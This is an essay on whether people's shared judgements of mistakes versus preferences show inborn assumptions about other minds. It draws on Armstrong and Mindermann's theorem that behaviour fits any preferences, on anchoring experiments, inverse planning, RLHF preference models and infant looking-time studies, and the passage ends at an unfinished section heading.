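# Do People's Shared Judgements of Irrationality Reveal Inborn Assumptions About Other Minds?

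## Telling a mistake from a preference

When someone behaves oddly, onlookers tend to conclude either that the person has made a mistake or that the person wants something most people don't. A commuter who boards a train going the wrong way has made a mistake, while one who gets off two stops early every evening probably likes the walk. People make these judgements all day, mostly without effort, and often agree about them. Psychologists study the skill as part of how people understand other minds. Researchers in artificial intelligence have a practical interest in it, because a machine that learns what people want by watching them has to avoid treating their mistakes as preferences.

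Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, illustrates the problem in a short essay, *Three anchorings*, with three ways of selling chocolates. In the first, a buyer considers the last two digits of their social security number, says whether they would pay that much for the chocolates, and then names the price they would actually pay. The digits pull that price up or down, which psychologists call anchoring. Armstrong observes that almost everyone regards this as a bias, and that nobody defends it as a real fondness for prices near a recently heard number. In the second, there are no digits, but one seller has ordinary manners and the other is very rude. Armstrong is confident that people would pay the rude seller less, and he expects them to disagree about whether that is a bias. Rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but many people would say it is reasonable to care about manners when dealing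 with another person. In the third, the only difference is that one batch is delicious and the other disgusting. People pay more for the delicious one, and he predicts that almost nobody will call this a bias, since "taste" is close to being another word for preference.

From the outside these sales look the same. One detail changes, and the price changes with it.

The sale with the digits comes from an experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), in which 55 MBA students saw six products, including Belgian chocolates. The students said whether they would buy each product for a dollar figure equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which of the two answers could lead to a real purchase, so a careless answer might cost money. Students whose digits fell in the lowest fifth offered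 an average of $9.55 for the chocolates, while those in the highest fifth offered $20.64. Yet the students still ranked the products sensibly, with more than 95% valuing a cordless keyboard above a cordless trackball. A single student's prices would therefore have looked like orderly tastes.

*Anchoring in economics*, a later meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that anchors had a moderate influence on prices, smaller than the early studies reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results on anchoring of every kind and found a large average effect, but the effect was smaller or even absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had incentives to answer well. The original experiment used a more or less random anchor and real purchases. These findings don't undermine Armstrong's example, which requires only that people would call the influence a bias where it does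 occur. A bigger weakness is that he is predicting people's verdicts himself, without a poll to support him.

Armstrong sharpened the example in a follow-up, *Anchoring vs taste*. In one scenario, a buyer spins a wheel that gives either £0.01 or £100, then offers £1 for a bar of chocolate after the low number or £3 after the high one. In the other, the buyer watches a film scene that reveals whether the bar contains nuts, then offers £1 without nuts or £3 with them. Most people would want to say that the wheel biased the buyer and that the film gave the buyer information about the taste. The prices are the same in both scenarios, so they don't justify this distinction. Armstrong justifies it by making assumptions about what goes on inside the buyer.

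If people do agree about the wheel and the nuts, does their agreement show that they share inborn assumptions about other minds? And could a machine that learns preferences use those assumptions? *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2017) comes close to answering yes to the first question. It proves that behaviour alone is compatible with any preferences, and concludes that people who agree must be using "shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations". Armstrong is hopeful about the second question, and *Three anchorings* ends by suggesting that machines able to tell such cases apart could start to infer human preferences from behaviour.

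### A vocabulary for wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann use three objects to describe a person. The policy is a complete description of what the person does in every situation, including one price after hearing 12 and another after hearing 93. The reward function describes what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a score. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into the policy, and it contains all of the person's good sense and biases. If p is the planner and R is the reward function, then p(R) is the policy.

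A planner-reward pair splits behaviour into what someone wants and how well they pursue it. At least two pairs fit the buyer with the social security number. In the first, the reward function includes only chocolate and money, and irrelevant numbers skew the planner's estimates. In the second, the planner makes no mistakes, and the reward function also includes a preference for prices close to the last number heard. Both pairs produce exactly the same offers.

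An observer needs more than the observed behaviour to choose between these explanations. A prior is how probable the observer takes each explanation to be before seeing the evidence, and an observer whose prior gives almost no probability to a love of recent numbers will pick the biased planner. Inductive bias is a broader term for anything in a learner that makes it favour some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. A prior is one kind, but a learner that cannot represent a love of recent numbers also has an inductive bias, though it never assigns that idea a probability. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for an assumption about wants or rationality that no amount of observed behaviour can supply. "People do not care how close a price is to the last number they heard" is a normative assumption that would settle the chocolate case.

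A preference learner is an AI system that uses people's choices, statements or ratings to infer what they want. The best-known examples are used to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a program estimates a reward function that would explain their choices. The buyer's problem arises with every comparison, since a person may choose the longer answer because it is better or because its length impressed them.

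### Three senses of "innate"

Whether shared assumptions about other minds are inborn depends on what "inborn" means. The biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings that scientists have given the word, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). The ones that matter for judgements of irrationality are "present at birth", "not learned" and "shared by all members of the species".

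A trait can be present at birth, unlearned or shared by nearly everyone without being all three. A newborn can recognise its mother's voice because it learned the voice in the womb. Beards appear years after birth, but growing one isn't learned. Nearly every adult knows that fire burns, and most of them learned it.

Bateson complained that researchers switch between different meanings of "innate". They show that a trait is present at birth and then, without further evidence, treat it as unaffected by the environment. His own studies of imprinting, the process by which young birds attach themselves to a parent, showed that traits which appear early can depend heavily on particular surroundings. Scientific training does not seem to prevent this confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes questionnaires about birdsong in which scientists were as ready as laypeople to call a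 song innate if it was fixed, typical of the species, or useful to the bird, though the sample of scientists was small.

Agreement between people is evidence that an assumption is typical, at least among the people who agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the assumption is unlearned, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

"Innate" here means present without having been learned from experience of the matter in question. An assumption about how agents behave is innate in this sense if infants do not get it from watching agents or dealing with them. It may first appear only at ten months, and later experience may change it. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, defines innateness similarly but more strictly, calling a cognitive system innate if it already works when the infant first gets usable information about the things it applies to. The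 definition used here includes "the matter in question" because a claim that something is unlearned has to specify which experience it rules out. Male brown-headed cowbirds, for example, develop their species' song without hearing other males sing, but the responses of females influence it.

Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, defends "not learned" as a good enough definition of "innate" for the study of the mind. One objection is that this definition lets in too much. The philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined a pill that teaches Latin to anyone who swallows it, without any learning. The skill would be unlearned, but hardly anyone would call it innate. Ritchie replies that theories of how the mind develops consider only learning and the equipment that makes learning possible, and that the pill is neither. The reply also means that a nativist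 about other minds has to show that people start out with assumptions about agents in particular. Showing only that they start out with something would settle little, because everyone in the debate accepts some unlearned equipment. Something must explain why children learn about the world and rocks don't. The dispute is over how much of that equipment is specific to a subject such as language or other minds, and how much is general machinery for learning anything.

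### From wants to actions and back

To infer wants from actions, an observer needs a rule for how wants produce actions. The usual one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × utility)

The utility of an action is the total reward it leads to, with costs counted as negative numbers. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best option.

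Suppose someone is walking to a bakery and can take Mill Street, with a utility of −5, or Hill Street, with a utility of −8 because it is longer and steeper. With β = 1, the two exponentials are e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00674 and e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.00034. The probability of taking Mill Street is its share of the total, 0.00674 / 0.00708, or about 95%. Only the difference of 3 matters, so utilities of −105 and −108 would give the same probability. With β = 0.1 the probability falls to 57%, and with β = 3 it exceeds 99.9%.

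An observer who doesn't know where the walker is going can run the calculation backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the prior. Suppose the walker is going to either the bakery or the library. For the library the values are reversed, with Hill Street at −5 and Mill Street at −8. The walker turns into Mill Street. A walker bound for the bakery does that 95% of the time, and a walker bound for the library 5% of the time, so an observer who thought the two goals equally likely now gives the bakery a 95% chance. An observer who had given it only a 10% chance, perhaps because it is usually shut on Mondays, now gives it 69%. Psychologists and computer scientists call this inverse planning. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses it to predict how viewers will interpret animated characters, starting from equal priors and updating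 them with each move a character makes.

An observer can use the same arithmetic to weigh a mistake against a preference. Suppose the observer knows that the walker wants the bakery, and the walker takes Hill Street anyway. That choice had a probability of 5% if it was a slip, but 95% if this walker enjoys Hill Street, because the utilities are then reversed. If the observer's prior for such a liking was one in twenty, the two explanations are about equally likely after one walk. After a second walk up Hill Street, the probability of the liking rises to more than 95%, because two independent slips are very unlikely.

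Under noisy rationality, mistakes are random, so whatever a person does persistently must be what they want. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses this model to infer goals, describes the model as able to account for non-systematic departures from the best action. But anchoring is systematic, so an observer who had only the formula and could consider any reward function would eventually conclude that the chocolate buyers are fond of recent numbers, which nobody believes. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated poor choices make the inference inaccurate.

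Preference learners rely on the formula anyway. With two options and β = 1 it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out for language models: the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. A lead of 3 points gives a probability of 95%, as it did for the streets. The model fails when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as they sometimes do. If the data come from several kinds of people who want different things, pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to identify those kinds. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the formula but, instead of using the usual single β for all comparisons, lowers β where a cognitive bias has probably distorted the judgement, so that the learner infers less from that choice. Someone still has to decide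 which judgements count as biased, because the formula doesn't identify them.

### Measuring what infants expect

Infants have had little time to learn about other people, so they are good subjects for studying unlearned assumptions. They cannot report what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. In the looking-time method, an infant first watches familiarisation trials, which establish a pattern, and then test trials, whose outcomes either fit the pattern or break it. Researchers take longer looking at an outcome that breaks the pattern as a sign of surprise. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, a study run over Zoom, used four familiarisation clips and two test clips. Each clip froze on its last frame, and the trial ended when the infant had looked away for two consecutive seconds or after 30 seconds in total. *Generalizing across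 moral sub-domains* reports a typical result. After infants had watched a character help another, those who then saw the helper share resources unfairly looked for 22.5 seconds on average, while those who saw a fair division looked for 13.5. To compare such gaps across experiments, researchers divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual infants vary, and call the result d. Here, a gap of about 9 seconds divided by a standard deviation of about 8.5 gives d = 1.07, which is large by a common convention that treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Infants who had watched a character hinder another looked for about the same time whether the division was fair or unfair (d = 0.18), which suggests that they had no firm expectation. Infants also look longer at inefficient actions, as *Violations of physical and psychological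 expectations in the human adult brain* notes in a survey of such findings, but researchers still dispute whether this is because of expectations about minds or something simpler in the display.

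## The argument that agreement requires shared assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for unlearned assumptions in two stages. They first prove that behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, then infer the assumptions from people's agreement. The proof is mostly mathematics and takes up nearly the whole paper, while the inference takes a few sentences at the end.

### Any wants fit any behaviour

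Armstrong had introduced the problem in an earlier essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, using a simple machine that repeatedly presses button 0. If someone outside presses a button marked X, the machine switches to button 1, and pressing X again switches it back. Even though the machine's whole program is known, three different descriptions of what it wants fit its behavior. It may want to press button 0, and X works like coercive brain surgery, making it act against its wishes. It may want to press button 1, and X frees it from annoying social obligations. Or it may always do what it enjoys, and X changes which button it enjoys.

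In the paper's general version, a person is always in one of several states and takes one action in each. The observer is generously assumed to know the person's whole policy, which is the action they would take in every state, including states that never come up. Watching the person for longer would therefore tell the observer nothing new, and neither would asking them questions, since the policy already includes their answers. A planner-reward pair is "compatible" with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy.

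According to the first theorem, for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always produces the policy in question. Someone who plays the piano every evening could therefore have a reward function that values only silence, as long as their planner produces piano playing regardless. The theorem also states that any planner that can produce the policy will do so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore doesn't limit what a person might want, and it puts very little limit on how they might plan.

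A machine that has to act on its guess can therefore do badly. Its regret is how much less its policy earns than the best policy would have, measured by the person's true reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft for the 2018 NeurIPS conference noted that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. The reviewer thought the paper's result about simplicity was the new and important part.

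### Three pairs that fit every policy

Some of the wrong explanations are very simple. A reduced version of the case of the chocolate buyer with the wheel has two states, a low number and a high one, and two actions, offering £1 and offering £3. As before, the buyer offers £1 after a low number and £3 after a high one.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that can be built for any policy. In the indifferent pair, every action has a reward of zero and the planner produces the policy regardless of reward, so the buyer wants nothing. In the greedy pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the buyer actually does in each state and 0 to anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. This buyer wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. The double negative reverses both halves of the greedy pair, so that the buyer's actual offers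 score −1 and the planner picks the lowest score. This buyer hates every offer they make, but makes it because they always choose the worst action by their own standards.

In the paper, a pair is "reasonable" if it matches human judgements about rationality. For this buyer, a crude version is that paying less is better whatever the wheel shows, and that a high number biases the planner. The reasonable pair can also be negated.

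| Pair | Rewards of £1 and £3 after a low number | Rewards of £1 and £3 after a high number | How the planner chooses | Offers made (low, high) | Offers that would earn the most (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores rewards and follows the policy | £1, £3 | Any |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest reward | £1, £3 | £1, £3 |
| Double negative | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest reward | £1, £3 | £3, £1 |
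| Reasonable | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Highest after a low number, lowest after a high one | £1, £3 | £1, £1 |
| Reasonable, negated | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Lowest after a low number, highest after a high one | £1, £3 | £3, £3 |

All five pairs produce the same offers, but they differ in which offers count as mistakes. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the buyer makes no mistakes, the double negative implies that every offer is a mistake, and the reasonable pair implies that only the £3 offer after a high number is one. The last column shows what a machine would do for the buyer if it accepted each pair and then maximised the reward. Only four policies are possible with two states and two actions, and each of the four pairs with a non-zero reward function leads to a different one.

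### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Results like this are usually easy to get around. Infinitely many rules continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but nobody worries about this because one rule is much simpler than the rest. In *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, Armstrong grants that most arguments for radical scepticism, such as Descartes's demon, don't matter in practice. He thinks human preferences are an exception because favouring simpler explanations doesn't help identify them.

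Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the buyer, whatever it is, needs a program of 1,000,000 bits. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", makes the program produce the policy. A few more instructions wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero, which produces the indifferent pair. Similar wrapping produces the greedy pair and the double negative. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, none of the degenerate pairs needs more than 1,000,100 bits, so they are always among the simplest pairs that fit.

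Much the same reasoning applies to any pair and its negation. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function turns a program for one into a program for the other. Reversing them again restores the original, so neither program can be much longer than the other. An observer guided only by simplicity therefore has little reason to believe that people want what they seem to want rather than the opposite.

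Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is almost as simple as another can still be much less probable. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The two minus signs in a negated pair need not add extra bits, because a program can describe the pair without them. A planner that looks for the lowest score is as short to write as one that looks for the highest, and a list of penalties is as short as a list of rewards.

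Program length also depends on the programming language. The proofs assume a language in which the basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, are short to write. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" prints the reasonable pair and every other pair takes pages of code, but that would just move the assumption about wants into the language. Human brains may be a bit like such a language. If people are born with concepts such as "wanting" and "slipping up", the reasonable explanation is short for them, even if it would be long in an ordinary programming language.

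According to an appendix, counting running time as well as length would not rule out the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair looks slow because its planner has to run the whole policy for every possible action to check whether the person would take it, so 50 possible actions require 50 runs. But the indifferent pair runs the policy only once. The greedy pair and the double negative can be made fast too if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's program, since it can then detect the trick and run the policy once. Penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners. Some people suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent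 in some situations and greedy in others.

### The part that is a conjecture

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. To conclude that simplicity would lead an observer away from the reasonable pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need that pair to be clearly more complex. They argue for this, but only as a conjecture. A proof would require an exact definition of "reasonable", which would already solve most of the problem.

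Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments. The first is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of numerical detail. It has to specify how strongly anchoring affects each person and each product, including why it seems to affect prices for chocolate more than prices for wine. The second is that people's judgements of rationality vary, so anyone writing down a reasonable pair has to make many choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. The third is that philosophers and economists have spent a very long time looking for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour and haven't found one. The reviewer who credited Everitt and colleagues with the regret result at first called the draft's version of this assumption strong and unjustified. The reviewer then found the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

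*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates a shorter argument for the same conclusion. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does, so an observer has to get the extra information from somewhere else. The example is an auction in which the buyer does best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. The announcer mentions a random number, then offers either milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour". Suppose the buyer bids about £8 for milk and £2 for dark, and a little more or less depending on the number.

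The buyer may prefer milk chocolate. Or perhaps they prefer dark, but the pleasant word "sweet" raises their bid for milk by £6 and the unpleasant word "sour" lowers their bid for dark by £6. Or they may prefer dark when nobody describes it, but enjoy chocolate more when it's described nicely, much as a placebo can help someone who knows it's a placebo. Each of these three explanations can be combined with either explanation of the number's effect, a bias or a fondness for recent numbers, so six planner-reward pairs fit the same bids. Picking one of six equally likely pairs takes about 2.6 bits of information, and the bids provide none of it.

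An experimenter might try to separate the pairs by letting the buyer choose the number. A buyer who enjoys matching recent numbers should choose a low one, since that makes a low bid enjoyable. A buyer with a bias would either choose their true valuation, to cancel the bias, or choose at random because they don't know they have it. But if the buyer chooses at random, a defender of the rational buyer can add another reward for choosing at random. Most people find this addition absurd, but Armstrong replies that it seems so only because they already assume a good deal about human beings, for example that people want money and are fairly good at getting it. He compares this to explaining lightning by Thor, which seems simpler than Maxwell's equations only to someone who finds minds easy to think about.

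Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy, such as social skills, can be very hard to specify as a program. So the feeling that "biased buyer" is the simple explanation shows very little about program length. The feeling also need not be inborn, since fluent readers find reading effortless after spending years learning it.

### Could the reasonable pair be the simplest after all?

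The proofs don't rule out a more hopeful possibility. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy, and the shortest program for the policy might itself consist of the person's real planner applied to their real wants. A degenerate pair would then be the reasonable pair plus some extra code, which would make it slightly longer. A strict preference for simplicity would therefore reject the degenerate pairs, though it might still fail to reject the negation. The arguments for the conjecture don't exclude this either. They give good reasons to think that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the conjecture is about whether the reasonable pair takes a longer program than the degenerate ones.

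The information argument doesn't settle it either, because a description that contains more information isn't always longer. A program that calculates the first million digits of π is far shorter than the printed digits, even though it contains a method that they don't reveal. Likewise, a reasonable pair could contain facts about bias that are missing from the behaviour and still be the shortest way to produce it.

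A decent reply is that the reasonable pair can be used to calculate both what the person does and how big a mistake each action is. Its program must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both. That program could be about as short as one for the behaviour alone only if there were a simple way to calculate the sizes of the mistakes from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. This is evidence rather than proof, but brains are full of habits, drives and reflexes, and it would be surprising if the shortest description of what a brain does divided neatly into wants and errors.

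Simplicity seems to guide some everyday judgements. Suppose someone says they care about the poor but gives very little, gives only when others are watching, and never checks where the money goes. One could find a separate excuse for each fact, but many people would conclude that the person mainly wants to look generous, which explains everything with one assumption.

### Would the same argument defeat physics?

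Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws, much as an observer explains behaviour by combining wants with a planner. Physics has degenerate pairs too. The initial conditions might be an empty void, with a single law that specifies what happens at every moment, or they might contain the entire history of the universe, with laws that do nothing. As with the degenerate pairs for a person, both can be constructed from the true explanation with little added complexity. If the existence of such pairs shows that simplicity cannot identify wants, it should also show that simplicity cannot identify the laws of nature, and few scientists would accept that.

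One answer is that physicists mostly want to predict events, and any pair that produces the right events will do. Predicting what a person will do likewise requires only their policy. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong says the purpose of splitting behaviour into preferences and errors is instead to find out what people want so that someone can satisfy it. This answer is incomplete, because physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and they need the right split for that too. If the only law were "these events happen", publishing a country's nuclear launch codes would have changed nothing.

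A better answer is that physicists have evidence about how to separate laws from conditions. They see the same laws act on a huge variety of conditions, and can set up new ones in a laboratory. An observer of a person sees one planner working with one reward function, and never sees what that planner would do with a different reward function.

Filan (2020) interviewed Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose team had tried to infer what simulated people wanted from their behaviour. Shah agreed that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot tell a perfectly rational agent from a perfectly irrational one with the opposite wants. In his team's experiments, simulated people moved around small grids in search of rewards, with faults such as overconfidence, short-sighted planning or too strong a preference for getting things soon. The team trained a neural network on their behaviour in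 many grids with different rewards, so that it would learn both how they planned and what they wanted. The team then worked out the best policy for the learned rewards and measured how much of the true reward that policy earned.

With no further assumptions, the learner earned roughly zero on average, about what a random guess would earn. The network used a single planner for all the grids, and Shah noted that neural networks tend to favour simple solutions, so the experiment was a small practical test of whether simplicity is enough. The test isn't decisive, because the simplicity that neural networks favour isn't the same as short program length, and nobody searched for the shortest explanation. The learner improved somewhat when the team either told it the true rewards in half of the grids or started it with a nearly rational planner. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's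 sense.

The comparison with physics exposes a gap in the argument, because the existence of degenerate pairs doesn't by itself show that simplicity fails. But the comparison doesn't show that simplicity works for people, and the limited experimental evidence suggests it doesn't.

### From agreement to shared assumptions

A machine that has only someone's behaviour to go on is stuck, yet people make these judgements every day. The closing argument of Armstrong and Mindermann is very short, and can be written out like this:

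1. People regularly judge what others want and when others are being irrational.
2. Different people's judgements of the same behaviour often match.
3. Neither the behaviour nor a preference for simplicity settles these judgements, and this is as true for human observers as for machines.
4. So anyone who makes such judgements relies on further assumptions about wants and rationality.
5. Since the judgements match, people must share many of these assumptions.
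6. People cannot have learned the assumptions by observing behaviour, because behaviour fits any wants until an observer assumes something.

Nobody is likely to dispute the first premise. The second is a factual claim about how people judge, but the paper cites no measurements to support it. Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft complained that its claims about human behaviour had no experimental support and that no human took part in any task.

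The third premise combines a theorem with the conjecture. The theorem shows that behaviour alone doesn't settle the judgements. If the conjecture is false, however, people might agree mainly because they all prefer simple explanations, as they would for planets and diseases. That preference might well be unlearned, but it wouldn't be an assumption about minds in particular. People would still have to tell a pair from its negation, but to do that they may only need to assume that others usually get closer to what they want.

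Even if the third premise holds, it doesn't show how much people have to assume. A couple of bits would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs individually, but slightly altered versions would then take their place, such as a buyer who is indifferent on Tuesdays and greedy for the rest of the week. Excluding those takes more information, and excluding their successors takes still more. An observer who excluded every variant would have specified the reasonable pair in full. Human assumptions could be anywhere between these extremes, from a few general rules to a detailed picture of how people work.

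People can also reach the same judgement from different assumptions. One onlooker may call the wheel's influence a bias because numbers on a wheel have nothing to do with chocolate. Another may call it a bias because the buyer would be embarrassed to find out about it. These two could disagree about a buyer who pays more because the wrapper is pretty and isn't embarrassed about it. Agreement on a single case is therefore weak evidence of shared assumptions, but agreement across many different cases would be much harder to explain without them.

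The last step depends on what counts as observation, and the theorem covers everything a person does, including what they say. A listener can take "I'd be exercising now if I had any sense" as direct evidence of a mistake only by assuming that the speaker is sincere and knows their own mind. The assumptions need not be inborn, because people might learn them from one another.

The theorem doesn't cover what goes on inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has the weaker hand. In that case, she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above 50%. Or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting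 him win big. She would then make the same call by estimating her chances from Bob's confidence and calling if they are below 50%.

Someone who could read Alice's mind like a computer program could work out her motive, provided they knew which part of the program stood for the cards and which for Bob. Ordinary onlookers can't do this, but they could watch her play when she knows what cards Bob is holding, and most would then be confident about her motive. But according to a footnote in the paper, people who interpret her play in this way are already making a great many normative assumptions.

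### An evolutionary explanation

*Humans interpreting humans* offers an account of why people would share such assumptions. Armstrong begins with three statements that he expects most people to accept without evidence from brain scans. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. Drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. A close friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you.

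Armstrong attributes this agreement to natural selection being "lazy". Different people use the same kind of mental machinery to judge one another, and each person tends to judge others with the machinery they use to judge themselves. If so, Alice's view of her own motives should mostly match Bob's view of them, and Bob's should mostly match everyone else's. This would explain why onlookers agree with each other and why the person they are watching usually agrees with them. Armstrong adds that the agreement is far from perfect and varies between cultures, between individuals and within one individual. He also proposes using people's judgements of one another as a normative assumption for machines.

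The essay gives no evidence for this account, but it does suggest a test. If people judge others by themselves, they should misread others in predictable ways. Unusually trusting people, for example, should see too much trust in others. The three statements are poor evidence for anything unlearned. Nearly every adult has been angry and has seen anger in others, and most have watched drunk people's plans go wrong. They would probably agree about anger and drink even if they had learned everything they know about both. The machinery that people share might itself be for learning, which would lead people with similar experiences to similar conclusions.

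Shared machinery would also produce agreement even if the judgements were wrong. If everybody misread a kind of behaviour in the same way, onlookers and the person they were watching would all agree about it.

### Agreement and disagreement in the same paper

Armstrong and Mindermann rely on people's disagreements as well as their agreement. To support the conjecture, they cite studies in which judgements of behaviour and rationality differed between cultures, between people within a culture, and in the same person over time. They conclude that any division of behaviour into wants and errors carries information about the culture, personality and past of whoever makes it. Less than two pages later, they infer from people's agreement that everyone must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

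Both claims can be true. In Armstrong's chocolate examples, people agree about the random digits and disagree about the rude seller. The paper describes human judgements as "often correlated", which leaves room for many exceptions. Still, the two claims support different conclusions about where the assumptions come from. If a judgement depends on the judge's culture, the judge probably learned at least some of the assumptions behind it, though perhaps from other people and not from the behaviour in question. More disagreement would support the conjecture but leave less agreement for unlearned assumptions to explain.

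The paper acknowledges in a footnote that psychologists discovered many biases only recently and that people are often blind to their own, which suggests that the intuitive grasp of rationality isn't very good. However, recognising a bias may be easier than predicting one. Someone who hears about the social security digits may immediately call their influence a bias without ever having suspected it existed. Shared assumptions might therefore be good enough to classify a case that someone else has described, but too vague to show where people go wrong or by how much.

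## Other ways people could come to agree

Maya and Leo have a neighbour who smokes a packet of cigarettes a day. Either he likes smoking, or he wants to quit and keeps failing. Before watching him, Maya gives "likes smoking" a probability of 0.9 and "wants to quit" 0.1. Leo gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose smoking a packet a day is equally probable under both explanations.

By Bayes' rule, an observer updates the odds between two explanations by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Maya's odds that the neighbour likes smoking start at 9 to 1, and Leo's start at 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio for every cigarette is 1, so their odds are unchanged after ten thousand cigarettes.

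Maya and Leo would soon agree if they could also learn from the neighbour's other behaviour. Suppose he buys nicotine patches, and that someone who wants to quit is ten times as likely to buy them as someone who likes smoking. Maya's probability that he likes smoking falls from 90% to 47%, and a second, independent sign of the same strength lowers it to 8%. Leo's falls from 20% to 2%, then to well below 1%. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that the "likes smoking" explanation can be extended to predict the patches too, for example by supposing that the neighbour also enjoys looking as if he is trying to quit. The likelihood ratio then goes back to 1, and only a prior can count against the extended explanation.

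Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point in terms of probability. To work out how probable someone's behaviour is, given what they want, an observer has to consider every possible planner and weight each by its prior probability. Without those weights, the observer can't calculate an answer. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

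So the theorem does show that if Maya and Leo agree about the neighbour based only on his behaviour, they must have started with similar priors, but it doesn't show where they got those priors.

### What people learn from one another

Hardly anyone judges a smoker on behaviour alone. By adulthood, most people have heard smokers complain about the habit and have learned that nicotine is addictive, and some have tried to quit smoking. This could have moved Maya and Leo towards the same prior before they saw their neighbour.

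Shared language may explain some of the agreement. Words such as "craving", "slip", "temptation" and "addict" describe a pattern of behaviour and also imply a judgement about what the person really wants. A child who learns the word "addict" from adults learns that judgement too, without having to work it out.

The essay *Normative assumptions* suggests that the stories people tell about themselves have a similar effect. People explain themselves with a few broad emotions, such as shame and joy, and dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions. The influence of random digits on a price looks like a bias because no familiar story connects the digits to anything a buyer cares about. If the seller insults or compliments the buyer and the sale is broadcast to the world, the essay treats the effect on the price as perfectly rational, because people recognise public embarrassment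 as something to care about. Honour is another of these broad categories, though it used to be more popular. People who grew up with the idea may think that a man who fights a duel over an insult is getting what he wants, while others may think he has lost his temper with fatal results.

Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence of disagreement includes a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours. She found systematic differences, which she attributed to different cultural ideas of what a person is rather than to differences in experience or information. They also cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a puzzle about gambles, then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds. If an argument can change an adult's idea of what is rational, people could have acquired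 some of their earlier ideas the same way.

People also learn from introspection. Someone who has lit a cigarette while wishing they hadn't knows something about their own smoking that no onlooker can see, and may assume that other smokers are similar. Knowledge of the body helps too, since withdrawal symptoms explain why a person might go on smoking without enjoying it. Neither source is conclusive, because introspection covers only one person, who may be mistaken, and facts about the brain need interpreting, as Alice's thoughts did in the poker game.

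### Does trusting testimony require an assumption?

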